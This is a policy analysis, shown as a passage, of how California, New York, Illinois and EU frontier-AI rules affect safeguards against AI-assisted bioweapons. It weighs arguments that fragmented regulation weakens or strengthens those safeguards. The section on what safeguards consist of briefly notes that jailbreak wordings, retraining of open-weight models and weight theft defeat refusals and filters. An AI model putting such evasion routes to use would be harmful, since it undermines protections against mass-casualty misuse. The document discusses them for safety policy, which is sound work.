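# Whether regulatory fragmentation weakens or strengthens AI biological misuse safeguards

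## Biological misuse safeguards and the rules that now govern them

Biological misuse safeguards keep an AI model from helping someone cause biological harm, for example by growing, altering or releasing a dangerous pathogen. The companies that build the largest general-purpose models adopted these safeguards voluntarily before governments began to regulate them. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful models, and the European Union's AI Act covers many of the same models when a company offers them in Europe. One model can therefore fall under four regimes, each made up of one government's rules and the body that enforces them.

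Regulatory fragmentation means that several governments regulate the same model with rules that differ in scope, content, deadlines or enforcement. Critics say it weakens safeguards because it turns safety work into paperwork and lets activity move to places with laxer rules, and many want a single federal rule instead. Others think it strengthens safeguards because a model offered everywhere tends to meet the strictest rule, and later laws build on earlier ones. Much of the dispute depends on what the safeguards are and how much the laws require of them.

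### What the safeguards consist of

A developer first needs to know whether its model can give a person real help with a biological weapon. Biology evaluators, many of them with laboratory training, design the tests. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide to meeting the AI Act, lists the usual methods, including question-and-answer sets, longer tasks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and human uplift studies. An uplift study gives one group of people the model and another group only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compares their results to estimate how much the model adds. Evaluators also like to test a version of the model without its safety training, because refusals reveal little about what the model knows.

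If tests find a worrying capability, developers add safeguards. They can remove hazardous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also run separate filters that check each prompt and answer and block dangerous ones. Account checks let a vetted vaccine laboratory make requests that are closed to anonymous users. After release, developers monitor use for suspicious patterns. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

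All of these barriers have gaps. Users find wordings that get round a model's refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model can often remove them. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect open-weight models, whose parameters people can download, run and alter themselves. Barriers can also block legitimate research, because some of the knowledge that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous is also needed by vaccine researchers. The Code therefore favours methods that reduce biosecurity risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

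Evaluators write and grade the tests, engineers build the refusals and filters, and policy and legal staff draft the public documents, decide what to redact and deal with regulators. To summarize a biological risk assessment, the lawyers need help from the people who ran it. The state laws specify little about who inside a company is responsible for what, but the Code is more detailed. For example, it accepts as sufficient an arrangement in which a board committee oversees the risk and executives such as the head of research are responsible for managing it. A separate executive, who does not run research or products, monitors those executives, and an internal audit function checks the whole arrangement.

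### Four sets of rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has much more extensive duties. It must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessment. It must also send the state a summary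 of the risks from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months.

The statute is less strict for smaller frontier developers. Their transparency reports need only include details such as the release date, supported languages and any restrictions on use. They must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the statute's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois limit their main penalties in the same way.

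Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments of March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's main definitions almost word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which keeps those definitions and adds an annual audit.

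The EU's AI Act is binding and broadly requires the makers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code supplies the detail, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety and security chapter only. Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means.

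CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that every signatory to the Code must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In a sample framework based on the Code, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes this as the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents, including by lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, gives the Commission's July 2025 schedule for the AI Act's duties on these models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones. The Code has no penalties of its own, so fines are imposed under Article 101 of the AI Act.

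| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations); most duties fall on those with revenue over $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California | Signatories with "systemic risk" models: 10^25 operations or more, or designation by the AI Office |
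| Biological risk | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Enabling biological attacks or accidents; no fixed casualty figure |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow; review yearly | Publish "in detail" and follow; review yearly | Publish and follow, from 1 January 2028; review yearly | Follow; give the AI Office the full text; publish a summary where needed; assess at least every 12 months |
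| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days by type of harm, with 10 for a death |
| Audit | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit of compliance, from 1 January 2028 | No yearly audit; outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
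| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | European Commission's AI Office |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with later dates above | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 (new models) and August 2027 (existing models) |

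The United Kingdom has no comparable statute, and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. China requires security assessments and registration for many public generative AI services, and its official guidance on AI risk mentions biological weapons. However, it has no law centered on published safety frameworks for frontier models.

For biology, the American definitions are narrower than they first appear. The three state laws exclude information that a person could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Most of the relevant events in their definitions of a critical safety incident also involve actual harm. Suppose a user gets past a model's filters and obtains serious help with enhancing a virus, but the developer notices and closes the account, and nobody falls ill. The safeguard has clearly failed, yet no state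 law lists this as an incident that the developer must report. Theft of the model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury.

The Code is stricter on both points. A signatory must report the theft of model weights within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has been harmed. After a near miss, it may also have to update the risk report it gave the AI Office.

Another gap is that all four sets of rules cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised tool that designs proteins or viral genomes falls outside them, however capable it is.

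### Duplicate, divergent and conflicting rules

Complaints about a patchwork of AI laws can refer to duplicate, divergent or conflicting rules. Rules are duplicates when a developer owes the same duty to several regulators. They diverge when they set different thresholds or deadlines for a similar duty. They conflict when obeying one means breaking another. A company can comply with duplicate rules by filing the same thing several times and with divergent rules by following the strictest, but it cannot comply with all the rules when they conflict.

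The state laws duplicate some duties. From January 2027, a large frontier developer will send its summaries of internal-use risk to California, New York and Illinois, each through a separate reporting channel. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's existing portal. Developers will also have to report each critical safety incident to all three states. New York and Illinois also require a large frontier developer to file a statement on its ownership and contacts and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. All three statutes describe their duties as cumulative with those under other laws. Each allows for accepting a sufficiently strict federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, but none allows for accepting another state's rule.

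Still, developers duplicate less work for published documents than for private filings. Each state lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card, a technical report that companies usually publish with a model. The required contents are nearly the same, so one system card can satisfy all three laws, although Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard.

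The state rules differ most plainly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's 72 hours a "marked departure" from California's 15 days. California also counts from the discovery of an incident, while in New York and Illinois a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough to start the clock. A company that reports to all three states within 72 hours ordinarily meets all three deadlines. These differences hardly matter for a biological attack in progress, because all three states require a warning within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, when death or serious injury is imminent.

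The rules also differ on audits, which only Illinois requires, and on compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, so it covers many more models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The list probably misses some models because developers seldom publish these figures.

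Nothing in the four texts' rules on biological safeguards forces a developer to break one law to comply with another. A conflict would be most likely over disclosure, because the Code requires signatories to give the AI Office the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. For a biological test, this could include material that a US agency wants to keep in the country. The Code avoids this conflict by allowing redactions that national security law requires. The state laws also let developers redact published documents to protect public safety or national security. Conflicts could still arise in practice, for instance if regulators disagreed about a particular redaction.

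### Stating a safeguard and prescribing one

The CSIS report, from a Washington think tank, sets these laws in a wider field. It compares nine frameworks: six state bills (including SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024), the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. They converge on how to govern a model. All nine have developers adopt a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. They diverge on what to govern: which companies owe duties, how large a model must be, which risks count and how bad a catastrophe has to be. (CSIS also gives Illinois a 15-day incident deadline, but the enacted statute says 72 hours.)

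That divergence is much smaller for biology. Every US bill in the comparison covers biological weapons, and so does the Code. The extra risks on the European list, such as large-scale manipulation, have little to do with pathogens. The remaining disagreement is about the size of the model and the scale of the harm.

Agreement on method, however, does not determine how strong a safeguard has to be. Most of these laws require a developer to state its own safeguards and follow them, and few prescribe a level of protection. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a "very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency" and noted that the bill set no particular standards. The statute requires a safety framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its danger thresholds and what measures it applies when a model reaches them,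 but the developer chooses both the thresholds and the measures.

Two companies with equally capable models can set different thresholds for strict biological filters, and both comply if they follow their own frameworks. One might promise the filters as soon as a model can help a novice, and the other only once a model can help a trained virologist. A company may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

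This is still more than a voluntary promise, because a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework or misleads the public about whether it is following it. The penalties are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" frontier developer. But a company that quietly skips a biological test it said it would run now takes a legal risk, and SB 53 and SB 315 protect safety staff who report such a breach.

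Even the Illinois audit is a disclosure measure. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements. Nothing in the Act requires an assessment of whether the biological filters are good enough. By contrast, a June 2026 federal discussion draft would have auditors judge whether a developer's risk reduction is adequate, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

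The EU Code comes closest to prescribing protection. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, and the tests must be at least state of the art. CSET wrote that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Here too the company defines its own tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, but under the Code it must justify the choice in detail to the AI Office before the model reaches the market, or shortly afterwards if the AI Office allows a delay.

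No American state regulator has comparable leverage before release. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in New York, according to CSIS, but the final text dropped the ban. New York's new office can write further rules, and the statute's examples concern reporting and publication, such as providing information after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office.

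## The case that fragmentation weakens safeguards

Most critics of fragmented AI regulation write about AI in general, and many have hiring software or small start-ups in mind rather than pathogens. Three of their arguments still bear on biological misuse safeguards. Extra regimes may divert scarce experts, encourage regulatory arbitrage, and change what developers aim for when they design a safeguard. The numbered premises below present each argument in its strongest form for biology, sometimes adding a step that the critics leave out.

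### Diversion

In *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar sees the RAISE Act's similarity to California's law as the problem, whereas Governor Hochul presented it as progress towards a unified approach. Omaar points out that both laws cover the same companies and the same risks, yet compliance in one state does not count in the other, and New York adds requirements of its own. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that moves money from safety research to administration.

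Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the cybersecurity company Exabeam, makes a similar complaint about time. In an opinion piece, CyberScoop's *AI doesn’t care if it’s in California or Texas. It just runs*, Kirkwood argues that teams spend more of it on tracking state requirements than on building the most important controls. Applied to biology, the argument runs as follows:

1. Few people know enough about both biology and AI models to design a test for dangerous capabilities, or to judge whether a filter would stop a trained virologist.
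2. Each regime adds filings, deadlines and follow-up questions, even when it covers the same model and the same risk.
3. Lawyers cannot complete these filings without help from those few people.
4. A developer cannot quickly hire more of them.
5. Each added regime therefore leaves fewer hours for testing and improving safeguards.

The argument is most persuasive in an emergency. Suppose a user gets past a model's filters and releases a pathogen. The biologists who can explain what information the user got from the model are probably the same people who can fix the filters. Because the states set short reporting deadlines, several authorities would need answers from these biologists in the first three days, when they are also needed for the repair.

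In ordinary times, only the duplicated work counts against fragmentation. As an invented example, suppose a company's ten specialists work a total of 18,000 hours a year and spend 200 of those hours on each of four regimes, three state laws and the EU's rules, or 800 in all. If one federal law replaced the three state laws, the team would spend 200 hours on it and 200 on the EU's rules. Fragmentation among the states would therefore account for the other 400 hours, about 2% of the team's year. The real figures could be much higher or lower, and they can't be determined from Omaar's or Kirkwood's argument.

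The critics also largely assume, rather than show, that biology specialists are scarce. Omaar writes about capital and Kirkwood about security and risk teams in general. The closest support is in Frazier's *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), a legal scholar's critique of an early version of the New York bill that required yearly audits. Frazier notes a shortage of AI experts and qualified auditors. He adds that if several states passed similar laws and their courts interpreted them differently, a developer might have to host one state-specific auditor after another. New York later dropped the audit requirement, but Illinois adopted one.

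One version of the diversion argument counts against the claim that fragmentation weakens biological safeguards. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, worry that rules on catastrophic harm could draw a small developer's attention away from routine safety problems that affect more people. If they are right, those rules shift effort towards catastrophic risks, which include biological weapons.

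### Arbitrage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes regulatory arbitrage as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. Users can do much the same by choosing a supplier somewhere with looser rules. Frazier warns that badly drafted state laws make bad actors more likely to move their operations elsewhere or turn to foreign models. Bos asked the governor of Illinois for a veto in a June 2026 letter, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and predicted that frontier development would move to "more hospitable jurisdictions".

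Kirkwood argues that it would matter if even a few companies or users moved, because attackers exploit the weakest point. The economist Jack Hirshleifer had already formalized this idea in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which studied public goods, meaning goods that benefit everyone in a community whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually added up individual contributions to find out how much of the good the community gets. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, or X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where each x is one member's contribution and X is what everybody gets.

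In this example, three companies have equally capable models. Each company's contribution is the share of serious attempts to get biological weapons help that its safeguards block. The figures are again invented.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 90% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| A improves | 99% | 90% | 40% | 76% | 40% |
| C improves | 95% | 90% | 60% | 82% | 60% |
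| A strict law improves A, but B moves away and cuts its safeguards | 99% | 30% | 40% | 56% | 30% |

An attacker who can use any of the three models will go to C, and the improvement at A makes no difference. In the last row, a law has done exactly what its authors wanted at company A and has still left everyone less safe. The full argument is:

1. A person seeking help with a biological weapon can choose among several capable models.
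2. That person will find the model with the weakest safeguards, so the weakest supplier sets everyone's protection.
3. When some regimes are stricter than others, some developers or users move to the laxer ones.
4. These moves weaken the safeguards of the weakest supplier, or create a new weakest supplier.
5. Uneven rules can therefore reduce protection even while they improve the safeguards of the developers that stay.

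The strict minimum is an extreme case. *Weak Links, Good Shots*, a later work of economic theory, extends the model to "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others also matter. This is probably closer to how people misuse AI, since not every attacker compares suppliers. If half of the attempts in the table's first row went to C and the rest were split evenly between A and B, the three companies would block about 66% of them in total. Raising A's block rate from 95% to 99% would then increase that total by one percentage point.

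Hirshleifer's conclusion was also more hopeful than the arbitrage argument. Communities usually provide too little of a public good because each member hopes that others will do the work. This problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule, since nobody else can make up for a member who does too little. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the theory. But the result depends on contributors who value the good enough to do their share. The arbitrage argument requires suppliers that have much less reason to keep up with the others, because they earn money from lax safeguards and would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic.

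### Aim

Kirkwood also claims that when rules vary, large organisations can design their practices around minimum standards instead of the strongest ones. Other critics think safety laws reward paperwork. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) warned that the early RAISE bill risked "prioritizing compliance over actual safety outcomes". Frazier expected developers to write ever-longer testing reports as a kind of "accountability theatre". Perault and Ramaswamy add that a malicious developer could offer harmful technology and still comply if it followed the required procedures.

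These objections would apply to a single law as well. To turn them into a case against fragmentation, the argument has to explain why several regulators make the problem worse:

1. A regulator can check a document more easily than a safeguard. It is simple to see whether a company has published a summary of a biological test, and hard to tell whether its filters would stop a skilled attacker.
2. A company that answers to several regulators will look for one set of documents that satisfies them all.
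3. Protection beyond the legal minimum earns no credit with any of them, while a precise promise exposes the company to a separate penalty in each state if it breaks that promise.
4. Developers therefore write cautious safety frameworks and prefer measures that are easy to document.
5. Safeguards that are hard to document, or that go beyond the minimum, get less attention.

The third premise is stronger than it may look, because the state laws largely hold a large frontier developer to its own framework. If a company promises that outside virologists will attack its filters every month and then skips a month, it may have to answer to three attorneys general. It takes less risk with a vaguer commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) found in existing frameworks. The Center, which supports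 the Illinois law, points out that nobody can meaningfully audit such a commitment.

Some critics doubt that state officials could look beyond the documents. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) questioned whether California could recruit the necessary staff and noted that state legislators lack access to classified intelligence. OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), argued that states cannot carry out tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise.

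Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports a concern that companies might train models just below the law's compute threshold, or arrange their business to stay under its revenue threshold. Omaar worries that AI safety standards, which are still provisional, will become outdated once each state writes its own version into law. In Omaar's view, the country then gets "weaker safety" as well as slower innovation, because nobody is improving one shared set of safeguards.

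### Who makes these arguments

Several of the critics have a financial interest in lighter or more uniform rules. The Center for Data Innovation belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Bos represents NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups.

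According to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), the a16z founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have also put $25 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its offshoot Build American AI campaigns for federal rather than state rules and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Kirkwood's article praises Build American AI. Frazier, who directs a university programme on AI and law, and Rinehart, at the American Enterprise Institute, have no such obvious commercial stake.

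A company's interest can change, as OpenAI's has. When it published Lehane's letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork "could slow innovation without improving safety". By July 2026 it had joined Anthropic in endorsing the Illinois law, and the following month it asked California to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity during model development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the head of an AI control company suggests that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, and might also be necessary. A large developer may therefore gain from strict rules as well as lax ones, so its lobbying is a poor guide to whether a law improves safeguards.

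Much of the case against the patchwork is about the burden on companies, not about safeguards. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* complains that companies' focus shifts "from innovation to compliance". An opinion piece in Fortune describes a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance and paid more than $344,000 per project. Costs like these may be a good reason to simplify the law, but they do not weaken a biological filter. Bos also writes mostly about cost, and mentions safety research only as one possible use of the money spent on compliance. OpenAI warned in 2025 that state rules would fail to improve safety, which is a weaker claim than that they would damage it.

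Omaar, Kirkwood and Frazier argue that fragmentation makes people less safe, though only Frazier emphasises biology. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier (2025) said that AI had lowered the barriers to bioweapons faster than defences had improved, and called the response a national endeavour that state laws must not hold up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends some support from outside industry. It warns that incompatible national standards can make safety measures less effective, but it also lists reduced regulatory experimentation as a drawback of coordination.

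### What would have to be true

The diversion argument works only if filings take hours from the people who test and build biological safeguards, not just from lawyers and policy staff. Duplication between regimes must be the cause of those lost hours, since a single law would require filings too. The developer must also be unable to make up the loss by hiring, reusing documents or drafting filings with an AI model. Finally, the filings must do less for safety than the work they displace. Filings may themselves improve safety, for example when a scientist who has to explain a test to a regulator discovers that the test was poor.

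The arbitrage argument requires a weakly protected supplier whose model is good enough to give real biological help, and malicious users who can find it. Differences between regimes must also cause companies or users to move, and moving must free them from the stricter rule. A company may gain little by moving its headquarters, because New York's law covers models deployed in the state wherever their developer is based. Even if all these conditions are met, a uniform American rule would help only if it reached the weakest supplier. If company C operates entirely abroad, or if people run altered copies of its open-weight model, one federal law could leave protection at 40%, as three state laws would.

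The argument that fragmentation makes developers aim for paperwork instead of effective safeguards works only if legal requirements largely determine how strong those safeguards are. A company that fears a biological attack, a lawsuit or damage to its reputation has reasons to go beyond every legal minimum. The argument also requires that several regulators would push developers towards paperwork more strongly than one would. A single federal office would have to judge how well the safeguards work, because an office that only collected documents would also push developers towards paperwork.

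## The case that several regimes strengthen safeguards

Supporters of several regimes start from the fact, which many critics also accept, that a frontier developer usually offers one model in many places at once. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that AI is too big and changes too fast for one body to regulate. "Parallel beats serial", he writes, because independent bodies have independent ideas and cover areas that a single regulator would miss. He calls the cost of complying with several states' rules "a rounding error" for companies as rich as the frontier developers.

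On this view, a developer that has to build strong biological safeguards for one large market will often find it easiest to use them everywhere. Legislators elsewhere can then copy the rule and add to it, knowing that companies can meet it. Because the rules differ, people can compare them and learn which work. If one regulator is short of staff or too close to the industry, another can still act.

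One state's rule can spread because companies apply it elsewhere or because other legislatures copy it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A developer might apply California's rule to its users in Texas even if Texas never passes such a law. Texas might also copy California's law while developers are still giving Texans a less protected version of their models.

### How a strict rule spreads through the market

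David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) disputes the common belief that free trade weakens health, safety and environmental standards. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) explains his argument by contrasting Delaware with California. A company can register in any American state and do business in all the others, so states that wanted the registration fees relaxed their company law, and Delaware attracted the most companies. In Vogel's "California effect", standards rise instead, because producers that want to sell in a large, rich and strict market have to meet its rules. Once they have paid to comply, they benefit if their home government adopts the same rules, because they can then make one product for both markets and their local competitors have to meet the same standard.

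The effect is much stronger for rules about a product than for rules about how a company makes it. A steelworks has no commercial reason to adopt another country's emission controls, because they don't change the steel it sells.

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) extended the idea to the European Union. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of that article, sets out five conditions under which one government's rule becomes a global one. The government needs a market too large for companies to abandon, regulators with expertise and the power to punish violations, and the political will to be stricter than others. Its rule must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, unlike financial trading, which can go abroad to escape a tax. Finally, companies must find it hard or expensive to vary their product or conduct between markets.

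Bradford gives several reasons why a company might follow one set of rules in every market. Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemicals law because separate production would have cost too much. When the EU blocked the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, it stopped the deal everywhere, since two companies cannot merge on only one continent. But film distributors put region codes on DVDs so that they could treat each market differently, and carmakers fit different emission technology for different regions. Companies can also invent ways to vary a product by market when they previously could not.

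Fragmentation matters most when several governments are each strictest on a different point. A company that cannot offer different versions of its product in different jurisdictions must then meet all the strictest requirements at once, and Bradford notes that the combined standard may be tougher than any single government's. A frontier developer might follow New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, Illinois's audit requirement and the EU Code's requirement that safeguards withstand jailbreaks.

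Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to AI while the AI Act was still a proposal. They tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread through the market, partly because a few multinational companies dominate the industry and partly because the EU, by their estimate, makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. The prediction was less certain for general-purpose models, because the proposal, unlike the final Act, set no specific duties for them.

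They split a company's decision into two steps. It first decides whether to stay in the strict market, and if it stays, whether to offer the compliant version everywhere. A simplified version of their model needs three quantities:

- U is the cost of applying the strictest rule everywhere.
- V is the cost of keeping separate versions.
- W is the profit lost by leaving the strict market.

The strict rule spreads when U is the smallest. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

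| Situation | U | V | W | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that few customers notice | 20 | 50 | 400 | Apply the strict rule everywhere |
| Strict filters that lose customers | 500 | 50 | 400 | Keep separate versions |
| A strict market worth little to the developer | 20 | 50 | 10 | Leave the strict market |

U and V both include the cost of meeting the rule in the strict market, which a developer that stays must do whichever version it offers elsewhere. Suppose that this costs $15 million. In the table's first row, the developer is then comparing $5 million to extend the safeguards to everyone else with $35 million to maintain a second version. In the second row, extending them costs $485 million, perhaps because vaccine researchers in other countries switch to a rival whose filters block fewer of their questions. The bottom row shows why a small state acting alone has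 little influence, but a developer that already complies with a similar law in a larger state only has to pay for whatever the small state's law adds.

V depends heavily on how early in development the two versions must diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung discuss as "early forking". If a rule required a developer to remove hazardous biology from its training data, a second version would need a second training run, and V would be very high. A filter, by contrast, is separate from the model, so engineers could probably adjust it for each customer's location at modest cost.

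Other duties also vary in how easily a developer can limit them to one jurisdiction. Anyone can read a safety framework that a developer publishes online for California, but a developer can report an incident to New York within 72 hours and tell no other government. The California effect is therefore a better argument for some biological safeguards than for others. Filters are among the easiest to vary by location, though a developer would still have some reason to keep them uniform, since an attacker could disguise their location to reach the weaker version. Evidence is needed to show whether AI developers behave as the theory predicts.

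### How legislators copy and extend each other's laws

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways one government's law can lead another government to adopt a similar one. Legislators may copy a law because they think it is well made, or the first government may promote it in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby for the same law elsewhere. The first government may also use trade rules to pressure other governments.

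Copying and company lobbying are the most relevant to American states. A legislator in New York can borrow definitions that Californians have already debated. A developer that already follows California's rule loses little when New York adopts it, and may even gain if its rivals have to change more to comply. Vogel and Kagan call the resulting alliances coalitions of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal sellers who both benefited from bans on alcohol. OpenAI's recent request for stricter rules in California could produce such an alliance with safety campaigners.

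Vogel and Kagan also discuss a "demonstration effect", which they take from the legal scholar Peter Swire. When producers meet a strict standard in one place, they show that meeting it is technically possible at a reasonable cost. If a developer has already let outside biologists test its filters for one regulator, it will struggle to convince another that such tests are impractical.

The older evidence is mixed. Vogel and Kagan cite research showing that Canada tightened its car emission standards in response to changes in California and in US federal policy. But when the EU banned hormone-treated beef, the United States kept its own rules because changing them would have been expensive, and it lost an important export market. Siegmann and Anderljung say that company lobbying has commonly spread American and Californian rules, but that researchers have shown this for only one EU regulation,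 an environmental management scheme.

Copying makes laws stricter only if legislators add more than they remove. Illinois did this when it kept California's definitions and required an audit, but one case is little evidence about state legislation in general. A legislator can also copy a law and leave out the difficult parts. If successive laws do become stricter through copying, they also become more alike, so on this argument fragmentation is valuable mainly as a route to a stronger common standard.

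### Learning from different rules

In 1932 the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, takes a similar view of AI in GovTech's *Will Patchwork of State AI Laws Inhibit Innovation?* (2025). He expects states to borrow from one another and refine their laws as they learn what works.

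The political scientist Martin Landau gave a more general reason to value such variety in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on defence procurement, Landau argues that every plan becomes an experiment once it takes effect. Governments that do not know the best plan should therefore run several competing ones "both simultaneously and separately", because they cannot tell which works best without something to compare. He adds that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors.

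This fits biological safeguards in one respect, because nobody yet knows whether audits, fast incident reports or published tests do most to improve a filter. Landau's word "separately" is harder to apply, because the same few developers answer to California, New York and Illinois. If the Illinois audit leads a developer to strengthen the filters on its only model, people in New York get the stronger filters too, and comparing the two states will show no effect. The more completely the strictest rule spreads through the market, the less anyone can learn about it by comparing places. Researchers could still compare a developer's safeguards before and after a new rule, or compare the regulators, for instance by checking which regulator's incident reports contain enough detail to act on.

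Brandeis's assurance that a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country also fits biology poorly, because an epidemic that starts under one state's weak rules will spread to others. This matters less for the laws now in dispute, which add duties to what developers already do. If one of these laws fails, the main loss will probably be wasted effort.

### Insurance against a failed regulator

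Landau's paper opens with the emergency landing of an aircraft with a faulty rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the plane to compensate. Landau calls an airliner "a very redundant system" and thinks public administration should learn from it. According to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau relied on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Each spare part reduces the chance that the whole system fails by a constant factor.

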